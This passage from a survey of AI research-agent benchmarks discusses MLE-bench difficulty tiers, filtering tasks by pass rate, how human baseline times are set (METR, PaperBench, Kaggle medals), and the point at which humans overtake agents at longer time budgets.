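For the leading agents of 2026, the choice of tier matters even more. Six entries in the *ScienceFlow* comparison, including ScienceFlow itself and two versions of MLEvolve, have the same medal rate on the Low tier, 80.3 percent. Anyone who ran only those 22 competitions to save money could not have ranked the six. On the High tier, the same entries range from 40.0 to 46.7 percent, a difference of three medals in 45 attempts. Most of the separation comes from the Medium tier, where they range from 57.9 to 74.6 percent.

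ScienceFlow's large lead on the Medium tier also calls for some caution, partly because its agent used two GPUs in five of the Medium competitions where it won a medal. Its developers estimate that a limit of one GPU would reduce its overall rate from 70.2 to 63.6 percent, below MLEvolve's 65.3. They also ran one Medium competition, on speech recognition, with a corrected setup that earlier agents didn't have. The correction accounts for at most 2.6 points of the Medium lead.

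### What takes people long and what agents find hard

The tiers do predict how long agents take to win a first medal. ScienceFlow reports the average time for each competition, counting only the runs that won a medal. The median of these averages is about 1.5 hours for the Low competitions and 6.1 hours for the Medium ones.

Some competitions are exceptions, however. ScienceFlow won a medal in about 41 minutes in a High competition on identifying animals in wildlife camera photographs, and in less than two hours in High competitions on detecting objects in three dimensions and detecting contact between American football players. None of its three runs won a medal in four of the Low competitions, including the taxi fare contest and one on recognising dog breeds.

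Part of the explanation may be that the tier is based on the time needed to reach a sensible solution, whereas a medal depends on how good the other contestants were. A simple problem that attracted many strong entrants can therefore be in an easy tier even though a medal is hard to win. The tiers also leave out training time. An agent can write code much faster than a person, but it can't make the same training run finish sooner on the same hardware. Engineering hours may therefore overstate how hard a competition is for an agent if it needs a lot of code, and understate it if it needs many long experiments.

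*AutoMind* (Luo, Ou and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions into Easy, Medium and Hard, based on human experience and the results of earlier agents. Some competitions labelled High in MLE-bench became Easy, and some labelled Low became Medium.

Luo and colleagues also asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to score each competition's complexity on a five-point scale. A Low competition on identifying birds from sound recordings scored 4.0, the joint highest, while a High competition on predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade scored between 3.6 and 3.8. The scores reflect how complex a solution seems to a model, which differs from how long a person would take or how often an agent succeeds. Twelve of the 15 competitions scored between 3.6 and 4.0, so small differences in the ordering may not mean much.

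Earlier agents' results measure difficulty for agents more directly than human time does, but using them is a problem when the same agents are then compared. Luo and colleagues found that, with AIDE, GPT-4o beat an average of 53 percent of human competitors on Easy competitions and o3-mini beat 44 percent, but o3-mini led by 19 to 15 percent on Medium competitions and by 20 to 7 percent on Hard ones.

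GPT-4o's results came from earlier grading reports, and earlier results helped to define the tiers. If doing well on a competition made it more likely to count as Easy, GPT-4o's lead on Easy competitions would partly reflect how the tiers were defined. Each tier also has so few competitions that chance could explain much of the pattern. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that o3-mini is better suited to hard problems.

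### Floor and ceiling effects

A floor effect occurs when tasks are so hard that almost every agent fails them, and a ceiling effect occurs when they are so easy that almost every agent succeeds. Such tasks can't show which agent is better, and they shrink the differences in total score because they add nearly the same amount to every agent's result. If only 40 percent of the tasks in a suite separate two agents, and one leads by 20 points on those tasks, its lead on the whole suite is 0.40 × 20, or 8 points.

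In 2024, two of the weaker agents, Llama 3.1 with AIDE and GPT-4o with MLAB, both scored zero on the High tier. On the Low tier, they scored 8.3 and 4.2 percent respectively. A suite of only High competitions couldn't have shown which of the two was better.

The six-way tie at 80.3 percent in 2026 looks like a ceiling effect, although that score isn't a fixed limit. Praxist won medals in 20 of the 22 Low competitions, but under a more generous method of reporting. The Low tier can still distinguish between weaker systems. Removing the part of the ScienceFlow agent that decides whether to return to an earlier state of its work lowered its medal rate on the tier from 80.3 to 66.7 percent. Tasks that are too easy for comparing the leading systems can therefore still be useful for testing changes to one agent.

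Curators can reduce a ceiling effect without changing the tasks by making the standard for success stricter. Praxist won medals in 60 competitions and Claude Code in 55, but the gap widens to 49 against 34 when only gold medals count. Choosing the best officially scored attempt may have increased Praxist's gold count in particular, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily show how much better the agent is.

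### Removing the tasks that one model solves

Another way to avoid a ceiling effect is to test the best available model and discard the tasks it solves. This keeps the suite difficult, but it treats that model differently from all the others.

Suppose that agents A and B each solve 50 of 100 tasks, including 30 that both solve. If the curators use A as the reference model and remove the 50 tasks it solved, A scores 0 percent on the remaining 50. B scores 40 percent, because it solved 20 of them. Using B as the reference would reverse the scores.

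If agent A solves a of n tasks, and agent B solves u tasks that A doesn't, removing the tasks A solved leaves A with a score of zero and B with u/(n − a). If B solved exactly the same tasks as A, both would score zero. The bias is therefore smaller when models tend to succeed on the same tasks, as Kwa and colleagues found they do, but A, the reference model, is still at a disadvantage.

A would probably score above zero on a second run. Agents succeed on some tasks only part of the time, so a filter based on one run also removes tasks on which A was lucky and keeps some on which it was unlucky. In the extreme case where A has a 50 percent chance on every task, the remaining tasks are just as easy for it as the removed ones. Its score would rise from 0 to about 50 percent on the next run without any improvement in the agent. Running the reference model several times before choosing the tasks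 would reduce this error but not the bias against the model.

Filtering tasks by difficulty matters especially when comparing models with people. Kwa and colleagues point out that curators often choose benchmark tasks that current models struggle with compared with humans. This biases the comparison with human performance.

Another invented example shows how large the effect can be. A suite has 100 tasks, grouped by how difficult they are for agents. An agent solves all 40 easy tasks, half of the 30 medium ones and none of the 30 hard ones. A human expert solves 80 percent of each group.

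| Tasks that the curators keep | Agent | Human | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 55% | 80% | 25 points |
| Middling and hard | 25% | 80% | 55 points |
| Easy and middling | 79% | 80% | 1 point |
| Middling only | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

Removing the tasks that agents find easy more than doubles the human lead, while removing the ones they find hard almost eliminates it. Curators may remove hard tasks unintentionally, for example when they drop long projects to save money or exclude tasks whose results a program can't easily check.

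### Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty

Curators can use the pass rate, the share of past agents that solved a task, instead of relying on one reference model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested a rule that keeps only tasks with pass rates between 30 and 70 percent. The study used eight agent benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and customer service. One of them, CoreBench Hard, is about reproducing published research, but the study did not include MLE-bench or the other main machine learning suites.

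The rule comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that people developed for educational tests. In a simple version of the theory, the information that one task provides about an agent's ability is

I = p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the agent solves the task. The value is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At a pass rate of 30 or 70 percent it is still 0.21, but at 5 percent it is only 0.0475. By this measure, one task that agents solve half the time is worth about five tasks that they solve one time in twenty.

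Ndzomga compared the rule with five other ways of choosing the same number of tasks. To keep the test fair, the pass rates excluded the agents whose rank the smaller set was meant to predict. The table shows how closely each ranking matched the full benchmark's, averaged over the eight benchmarks and several types of test. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order.

| Tasks selected | Average rank correlation |
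|---|---|
| Pass rates of 30–70 percent | 0.910 |
| Easiest | 0.894 |
| Evenly spread over difficulty levels | 0.875 |
| Chosen one by one to predict past scores | 0.842 |
| Random | 0.816 |
| Hardest | 0.638 |

The 30–70 percent rule removed between 44 and 70 percent of the tasks on the seven benchmarks where enough tasks fell within the range. Selecting the hardest tasks worked worst by far, because agents that all fail can't be ranked. Selecting the easiest did surprisingly well, but mainly on benchmarks where most tasks were hard, so that the easiest were largely the same ones the rule selected. Ndzomga concludes that the choice of which tasks to exclude matters most, and that excluding the hardest is especially important.

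The rule fails when too few tasks have a medium pass rate. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, only four of 65 tasks had one, and the rank correlation fell to 0.74. Ndzomga recommends widening the range if it contains less than a tenth of the tasks, first to 25–75 percent and then to 15–85 percent. Curators also need results from five to ten agents on the full benchmark to begin, and from about fifteen for a stable selection.

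A smaller set of tasks can rank agents well and still predict their scores poorly. Ndzomga used the smaller sets to predict each agent's score on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in scores when the new agent resembled the earlier ones, but only 65 percent when its scaffold hadn't been in the data. In that harder test, the predictions also put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order. Such errors are presumably most common between agents with similar scores, which are often the ones people most want to compare.

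A selection of tasks also becomes outdated as agents improve, and MLE-bench's medal rates suggest this can happen within two years. Based on average medal rates in 2024, competitions with pass rates of 30 to 70 percent would have been mostly in the Low tier. By 2026, the leading agents win medals in about 80 percent of Low competitions and 40 to 60 percent of High ones, so many of the informative tasks are now in the High tier, which a curator might have discarded as too hard in 2024. Tier averages hide differences between competitions, but a filter set in 2024 would clearly need revision. Ndzomga advises running the full benchmark again after a large jump in capability.

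### More information per run, or the original range of work

Filtering makes the most sense when money is short and the goal is to find out which of several agents is better. One pass through MLE-bench's Low tier takes 528 GPU hours, compared with 1,800 for the full benchmark. On six of the benchmarks in Ndzomga's study, the 30–70 percent rule would save a median of about $447 for each new agent. Researchers could use the savings to run each remaining task several times. They would learn more from this than from a single attempt at many tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails.

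After filtering by difficulty, the score no longer describes the range of work the suite was built to cover. For example, an agent might solve 90 percent of a suite's 10 easy tasks, half of its 30 medium tasks and 10 percent of its 60 hard tasks, for a total of 30 out of 100. If the curators keep only the medium tasks, the agent's score rises to 50 percent. Anyone who reads that figure as the share of machine learning work the agent can do will overestimate the agent's ability.

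Ndzomga replies that such readings were never reliable, because the tasks in a benchmark aren't a representative sample of real work and many benchmarks contain faulty tasks or grading. A ranking only requires that better agents get higher scores, not that the scores measure ability accurately. This is a reasonable defence of filtering for a leaderboard, but a weaker one for comparisons with people, because the study tested only whether the smaller sets preserve the order of AI agents. People may do well on the tasks that most agents fail, and a filter based on agents' pass rates would remove many of those tasks.

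Hard tasks also matter for finding out whether any agent can do a certain kind of work at all. A rise in success rate from 0 to 5 percent on week-long research projects would hardly affect a ranking, but it would matter to a company that ties its precautions to what its models can do. A curator who filters by pass rate would have dropped those projects while every agent was still failing them. Running new agents on the filtered set, and occasionally running the strongest ones on the full suite, would keep most of the savings and still detect the rise.

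## How long do human reference attempts last, and who makes them?

Hard tasks help a suite compare agents with people only if someone knows how well people do on them. Curators have four main ways to find out. They can pay experts to attempt each task within a time limit, reuse the leaderboard of a past competition, take the best result from a published paper, or estimate how long a person would need. The claim that an agent beats humans means something different in each case.

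| Human standard | Who the people are | Time they had | What "the agent beats humans" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed attempt | Recruited experts, usually new to the task | Recorded, often up to eight hours | The agent did better than these people did in that time |
| Competition leaderboard | Teams that chose to enter | Often weeks or months, with no record of hours worked | The agent would have finished ahead of a certain share of the teams |
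| Published best result | Researchers in the field | Usually unknown | The agent beat the best score reported by a certain date |
| Estimated time | Nobody has to attempt the task | A judgement, sometimes based on similar tasks | The agent finished something that would supposedly take a person that long |

Timed attempts give the most direct comparison, but they take a lot of expert time. The human attempts for PaperBench lasted 48 hours and covered only three of its 20 papers. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a suite built from 20 published scientific benchmarks, has no human attempts. It says that the tasks need deep expertise and that bringing in the right experts for long enough wasn't possible.

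### Kaggle medals

MLE-bench doesn't need new human attempts because Kaggle has already ranked the people who entered its competitions. It uses Kaggle's medal rules, which depend on the number of teams in each competition.

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250–999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus one per 500 teams |
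| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus one per 500 teams |

In a contest with 50 teams, an agent can win bronze by finishing 20th, ahead of 60 percent of the field. With 5,000 teams, it has to finish in the top 500 for bronze and the top 20 for gold. The thresholds vary so that a medal reflects a similar level of achievement in contests of any size. An agent can still win a medal without beating the best people. In a contest with 1,000 teams, for example, 100th place earns bronze.

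In 2024, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9 percent of its attempts and beat the median team, a lower bar, in 29.4 percent. Winning a medal in every competition would be a much greater achievement than winning a medal in any one of them, since only nine people had medals from 75 different Kaggle competitions when Chan and colleagues checked.

Many Kaggle contestants also had weeks or months to work, while the agents usually had 24 hours. Kaggle often let contestants submit up to five times a day and see a score each time, which MLE-bench doesn't allow.

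An agent that enters an old image contest can start from a pretrained model that didn't exist when the contest ran. The complexity tiers account for newer methods, but the medal thresholds still depend on what the original contestants achieved.

The mix of medals o1-preview won may be a sign of this advantage. It won gold in 9.4 percent of attempts, silver in 4.1 percent and bronze in 3.4 percent, although there are more bronze places than gold ones. An agent that only kept up with the better contestants would probably win more bronzes. Newer methods could explain why it often finished far ahead, but so could weak competition or easier test sets.

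The test sets did change, because Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. Chan and colleagues usually set aside 10 percent of the public training data as a new test set, so the agent has less training data than the contestants did and is scored on different examples. In a contest on finding structures in kidney images, contestants had eight training images, while the agent has five and is tested on the other three.

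Chan and colleagues checked that the sample submissions scored similarly on the old and new test sets and that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the leaderboard. They expect scores to be comparable, especially on average. That expectation is reasonable for a total over 75 competitions, but in a competition with three test images, it would be hard to tell whether an agent just above the bronze threshold had really done better than a team just below it.

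### Published results

Curators who use published results must choose a cut-off date. As Foster and colleagues explain, AIRS-Bench uses the best public score from when the suite came out. An agent that beats this score a year later may still be behind the best human work by then. *NatureBench* (2026) also uses published results. Its 90 tasks come from papers in the Nature family of journals, and the standard for each task is the best score reported in its paper.

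Papers usually don't report how many hours or failed attempts a score took. Researchers can keep working until they have something worth publishing, while an agent's average includes its bad runs. Whether an agent beats the published record can therefore depend on whether one looks at its best run or its average. On one language task in *AIRA_2*, working out what a pronoun refers to, the best published accuracy was 0.854. A comparison agent built on GPT-5 averaged only 0.694, but it beat the published score in four of ten runs and reached 0.915 in its best one.

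### How METR sets human times

In METR's time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The people they recruited for HCAST and RE-Bench were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for being fast.

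The length of an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts:

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

METR uses the geometric mean of people's times, so if three people take one, two and eight hours, the task's length is about 2.5 hours rather than the ordinary average of 3.7. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 podcast interview, co-author David Rein explains that some people take much longer than others and that the researchers didn't want those times to dominate. METR also chose people with relevant expertise, because we would learn little from timing random members of the public on work they never do.

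The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out a problem with timing only people who can do a task. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as someone else multiplies two two-digit numbers, although the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to separate a task's length from the expertise it requires. A task's time rating therefore doesn't show how many people have the skills to do it.

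Leaving out failed attempts has a larger effect. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of about 460 attempts on the HCAST tasks, removing failures and attempts with other problems, such as using forbidden AI tools. They had too few attempts to estimate how the chance of success grows with time, and many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or interruptions.

Suppose two people finish a task in four hours each and two others give up after eight. The rated length is four hours, but the group worked for 24 hours in total, or 12 hours per success. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes tasks look shorter and so underestimates models. The bias is greatest for long tasks, on which people often succeeded less than half the time.

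Kwa and colleagues also calculated a 50 percent time horizon for the people, counting failures as they do for models. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had a slightly longer horizon of about 110 minutes. But Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low, partly because their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks where they could expect to earn more.

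These problems matter more for newer models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. An estimate that high depends on the longest tasks, which have the least reliable human times.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that hourly pay gave people a reason to work slowly. They earned $50–100 an hour, but whoever was fastest on a task also received a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time. At $75 an hour and an average of four hours, an extra hour would earn $75, while the bonus would be $300. Working slowly would therefore be a bad strategy for anyone with a good chance of being fastest, though someone who expected to lose might earn more that way.

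Witkin's objection to the sample is stronger. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he estimates that it had about three successful attempts per task. With so few attempts, one person can change a task's length considerably. If the slowest person in the earlier example had taken two hours instead of eight, the length would fall from 2.5 hours to 1.6.

### When researchers estimate the time

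Kwa and colleagues had no usable human times for 21 of the 169 tasks in METR's analysis, so they estimated those tasks' lengths from less formal trial runs and from similar tasks that people had completed.

METR also tested such estimates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that annotators had labeled with how long a fix would take. Four problems labeled as under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two labeled as one to four hours each took between two and three hours, so those estimates were about right. The annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. The contractors hadn't done this, which lengthens a short fix proportionally much more than a long one.

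Errors like these can change how fast AI seems to be improving. o1's time horizon was about six times as long as that of the older Claude 3 Opus on METR's own tasks, but about 62 times as long on SWE-bench Verified with the annotators' time estimates. The two suites contain different tasks, but Kwa and colleagues think part of the steeper trend comes from underestimating how long the easy problems take, which makes weaker models look worse than they are.

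For very long tasks, the only human reference available may be an estimate. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and that the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Nobody is likely to check that estimate by having someone do the work.

### Pass marks from 2, 8 and 32 hours

People attempting RE-Bench tasks had a fixed time to get the best score they could. Kwa and colleagues therefore rate every task at eight hours and count an agent's attempt as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked between seven and nine hours.

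If human scores are spread evenly around the average, about half of the people would fail by this standard, so an agent that passed 50 percent of the time would be roughly level with them. In 2025, o3 passed 40 percent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4 percent of the time. The people were allowed to use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than it would have been without them.

In an invented example, ten runs of an agent score 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. People average 0.30 after two hours, 0.60 after eight and 0.90 after 32. The agent's time limit stays the same.

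| Length of the human runs | Pass mark | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.30 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 0.60 | 40% |
| 32 hours | 0.90 | 10% |

The same ten runs look far better than human work in the first row and far worse in the last. The two results are consistent if the curators report the human hours along with the success rate. The agent usually achieves what a person does in two hours, and occasionally what a person does in 32. A headline claiming only "human-level performance" would hide the difference between those time budgets.

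If the pass mark changes, the task's rated length should change with it. If the curators set the pass mark using scores from two-hour runs but still rated the task at eight hours, the agent would appear to succeed on 80 percent of eight-hour tasks, twice the true rate in this example.

### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes also depends on how well people know the code. Kwa and colleagues tested this with a few real problems from one of METR's own code repositories. The staff who maintain that code had already fixed the problems as part of their work. METR then gave some of these problems to outside contractors from its pool of test participants, and maintainers graded the contractors' solutions as they would any proposed change.

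| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error about a missing file or folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | Acceptable as it was |
| Missing step in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | Needed changes first |
| One part of a two-part problem | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | Acceptable as it was |
| Simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | Acceptable, with small flaws |

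Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the lowest ratio comes from a solution that still needed work. These ratios come from only four comparisons, all from one repository, and one of them used a slightly different version of the problem. The exact ratios may not apply elsewhere, but the gap is large enough that it should be taken into account.

GPT-4o, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried the same repository's problems, and their results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. None of them managed to add the comments in about 30 runs. This is surprising given that a maintainer needed less than five minutes, but much less so given that a contractor took over an hour and a half.

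However, contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques used in the code, whereas the models knew them but struggled with the larger context. Human time can therefore be a poor guide to what is hard for an agent, even when the two happen to agree. When Kwa and colleagues gave files meaningless names in a search task and made the instructions less specific, the human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34 to 50 percent. The original instructions had led o1 to search for a term that didn't match the name of the report.

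If the contractor ratios applied to all of METR's tasks, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would equal 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's time. The real correction should be smaller, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge. Its contractors may also be more skilled than the average engineer, which would make the tasks' rated lengths shorter. To estimate how much of its own researchers' work an agent could do, an AI company would still need times from people who know its code.

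### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model, while the program still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

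It would be hard to tell whether 52 is impressive without the human figure, because the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic warns against focusing on the absolute number or treating it as a speed-up of real training. The human figure shows that a skilled person couldn't have made the starting program 50 times faster in a few minutes. It also places Opus 4 slightly below a person working for up to a day, and Mythos Preview far above.

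Anthropic reports only one human result, so the comparison doesn't show how far people would get with more time. A speed-up of 4 times is two doublings, and 52 times is about 5.7. If each doubling took a person as long as the one before, reaching 52 times would take about 11 to 23 hours. If each doubling took twice as long as the last, it would take 68 to 136 hours, or up to three and a half working weeks. A person might also run out of ideas and never reach 52 times.

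Anthropic also doesn't say how many people its estimate is based on, how well they knew the program or how long Claude worked. A team could do better than one person, and a specialist in fast GPU code better than a general researcher. Contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun can give a better idea of what people achieve when they work for longer.

Anthropic's report includes a longer human effort on a different problem: whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, but they worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people working a normal week. It is again unknown whether the researchers would have caught up in ten weeks or stopped making progress after two.

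## Who leads at short and at long time budgets, agents or humans?

In both PaperBench and RE-Bench, agents led at first and people led later. Researchers can detect such a change only by scoring both sides several times during the work, which gives a score-versus-budget curve for each. The budget at which the two curves meet is called the crossover. Both comparisons used models from 2024, so they can't show where the crossover lies for current agents, or whether there still is one.

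### People and o1 on PaperBench

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning, screening them by CV and a technical test. They collected three attempts at each of four papers, matching participants to the papers they felt most confident about. Participants received the same paper and clarifications as the agents, and almost the same instructions. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the human scores include some help from AI.

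The participants worked part-time and had up to four weeks. After one week, Starace and colleagues graded all three attempts at each paper, and only the best attempt continued. The participants recorded their hours, including time when their experiments ran overnight. The researchers used these records to grade each person's work as it stood after a given number of hours.

The agent was o1, a model from December 2024, in a scaffold that did not let it end the task early. It made three 36-hour runs on each paper, and the researchers graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours.

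o1 was ahead in the early hours, but its score hardly rose after the first one. The people started slowly, kept improving and were ahead after 24 hours. The human attempt at one of the four papers ended at that point. On the other three, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours, while o1 reached 26.6 percent.

More time also raised o1's score only slightly on the full suite. Its average over all 20 papers was 24.4 percent with a 12-hour limit and 26.0 percent with a 36-hour limit.

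The rubrics divide the work into writing the code, running it and matching the paper's results. The table gives the percentage score for each part. The human row covers three papers and the o1 rows apparently cover all 20, so the comparison is rough.

| | Writing the code | Running it | Matching the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 12 hours | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
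| Best human attempts | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

o1's extra 24 hours didn't improve its code score, and they added only a little to the other two. The people did better on all three parts, and their relative advantage was largest on the results, which depend on experiments that work. The scripts that agents submitted across the whole suite ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours. The agents apparently made little attempt to run experiments at full size. But even the best participants matched fewer than a tenth of the results.

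### How firm the human lead is

The scoring rule favours the humans, because their score is the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's is the average of three runs. Starace and colleagues report the individual scores from o1's 12-hour runs. Taking o1's best run on each of the 20 papers, as the human rule does, raises its average from 24.4 to 29.8 percent. A similar gain on the three papers would put o1 at about 32 percent, still nine points behind the humans.

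The human bonus may have been larger, because people probably differ more than runs of one model do. If scores for the three attempts at a paper were normally distributed, the best would average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The rule could then explain the whole 14.8-point gap only if the standard deviation was about 17 points, which is large but possible. Stopping two of the three attempts after a week had a small effect in the other direction, because it removed anyone who started slowly but would have finished first.

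Starace and colleagues treat the best of three attempts as an expert's score. This is reasonable for finding out what a skilled person can do, but too generous as an estimate of what a typical PhD student would do in 48 hours.

The comparison also covers only three papers. o1's average in the 12-hour runs ranged from 10 percent on one paper to 47 percent on another, so a different selection could have changed the gap considerably. The participants also had an advantage because they worked on papers they felt confident about, while o1 had no choice of papers.

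The crossover also depends on whether people's time is measured in working hours or calendar time. An agent can work for 24 hours in one day, but a person needs three working days. If the participants spread their 48 hours evenly over the four weeks, they would have reached 24 hours after two weeks, so o1's early lead would have lasted much longer than a day in calendar time. The exact hour of the crossover is also uncertain because o1 has no graded score between 12 and 36 hours, but its curve was so flat that this probably matters little.

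Starace and colleagues suggest that the people gained points slowly at first because they were reading the paper. Researchers who already knew the project, as METR's maintainers did, would lose fewer hours at the start, so the agent's early lead would be shorter.

In RE-Bench, agents also led humans at low time budgets and trailed them at high ones, on engineering problems with a different kind of scoring. This makes it less likely that the reversal was an accident of the four papers used. Starace and colleagues note that their result agrees with RE-Bench's.

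### Opposite headlines from the same two curves

Most suites report the comparison at a single budget. When the curves cross, that budget decides who wins.

As an invented example, suppose that an agent's score after t hours is

0.4 × (1 − e^(−t/2))

and that a person scores nothing in the first hour and

0.06 × (t − 1)

after that. The agent rises quickly towards a ceiling of 0.40, while the person gains 0.06 every hour.

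| Time budget | Agent | Human | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.25 | 0.06 | AI scores four times as high as experts |
| 4 hours | 0.35 | 0.18 | AI nearly doubles the experts' score |
| 7.5 hours | 0.39 | 0.39 | AI draws level with experts |
| 8 hours | 0.39 | 0.42 | Experts still ahead of AI |
| 16 hours | 0.40 | 0.90 | Experts more than double AI's score |

The same agent and the same person can each come out ahead, depending on the time budget. A curator who can afford only two hours of an expert's time will report a large win for the agent, while one who can pay for two working days will report a large loss. Both reports are correct, but readers of either one would get the wrong idea about who leads at the other budget.

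The result at eight hours is especially sensitive to small changes because it is close to the crossover. If the person gained 0.05 an hour instead of 0.06, the crossover would move to 8.9 hours and the agent would lead at eight. A slightly weaker group of experts would therefore reverse the result. A change of that size would not reverse the results at two or 16 hours.

### METR's apple-picking model

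METR researchers Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation for curves of this shape in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare the possible improvements to a program with apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, while an agent picks faster but can reach only the low ones, so it eventually runs out of apples to pick.

In the simplest version of the model, the share of apples still on the tree is

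λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts of human and agent effort, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which humans and agents find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can pick.

An agent working alone picks λ × (1 − e^(−r_A x_A)) of the apples, which can never exceed λ. The example above used this curve with λ at 0.4 and r_A at 0.5 per hour. A person working alone picks 1 − e^(−r_H x_H) of the apples, which gets closer and closer to all of them. Cunningham and Shetty measure effort in money, but hours are simpler for an illustration. If the person's rate is 0.05 per hour, also an invented figure, the agent leads for about the first ten hours and the person leads after that.

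If agents start faster than humans but can't reach everything, the model predicts that they lead at short time budgets and fall behind at long ones.

It also predicts that earlier human work on a problem doesn't affect this comparison. People pick high and low apples at the same rate, so the proportions on the tree stay the same. In the example, 37 percent of the apples are left after 20 hours of human work, but 40 percent of those are still within the agent's reach. Humans and the agent both gain less per hour, but the crossover is still at about ten hours.

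Earlier work by agents makes the crossover between agents and humans come sooner, because agents make only the easy improvements. If another agent has already worked for two hours, the crossover falls from ten hours to less than four. If it has worked for four hours, a new agent is slower than a person from the first minute. The same agent can look much better or much worse depending on whether the curators start it from code that agents have already improved.

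For the same reason, running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. As Cunningham and Shetty put it, one agent can be as good as one human without two agents being as good as two humans. In the example, an eight-hour run picks 39 percent of the apples. A second eight-hour run continuing from there adds less than one percentage point, because the first took nearly everything within reach. A person picks 33 percent in eight hours and another 22 percent in the next eight. Running two copies of the agent side by side doesn't help either, since they search the same low branches.

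The crossover is also the wrong time to replace the agent with a person. It makes sense to switch as soon as a person would add more per hour than the agent, which happens after

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln(λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H))

With the numbers above, this is about 3.6 hours. Suppose an hour of agent time costs the same as an hour of human time, and the total budget is ten hours. The agent alone picks about 40 percent of the apples, and a person alone picks about 39 percent. If the agent works for 3.6 hours and the person for the remaining 6.4, they pick 52 percent. A suite that only compares the agent alone with the person alone would show a tie and miss that splitting the time between them is the best option.

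### How well the model fits the evidence

Cunningham and Shetty support the model with examples of agents finding many small improvements and few deep ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training code for a small language model. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by roughly 11 percent. Karpathy considers the gains real but not groundbreaking.

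In the NanoGPT speedrun, people cut the training time by 21 percent with Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights. Two improvements from AI systems gained about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, one by replacing slow loops with faster library calls and the other by combining two operations on the GPU. The comparison favors people, though, because Muon dates from October 2024, when a run still took half an hour and there was much more to gain. The AI systems arrived after people had made most of the big improvements.

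One example fits less easily with the view that agents make shallow improvements. A system called TTT-Discover wrote a piece of GPU code that ran more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. Expert engineers said its strategy was similar to that of the best people but better executed. The shallow-improvement view can explain why an agent beats a human record, because people may have missed some easy improvements. It can't explain why an agent does better on a problem whose main ideas people had already found, unless better execution also counts as an easy improvement.

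PaperBench is consistent with the model but hardly tests it. If the human curve had the model's shape and passed through 41.4 percent at 48 hours, it would reach o1's 26.6 percent after about 28 hours, close to when humans took the lead. But a straight line would give about 31 hours, so we can't tell the two shapes apart from these data.

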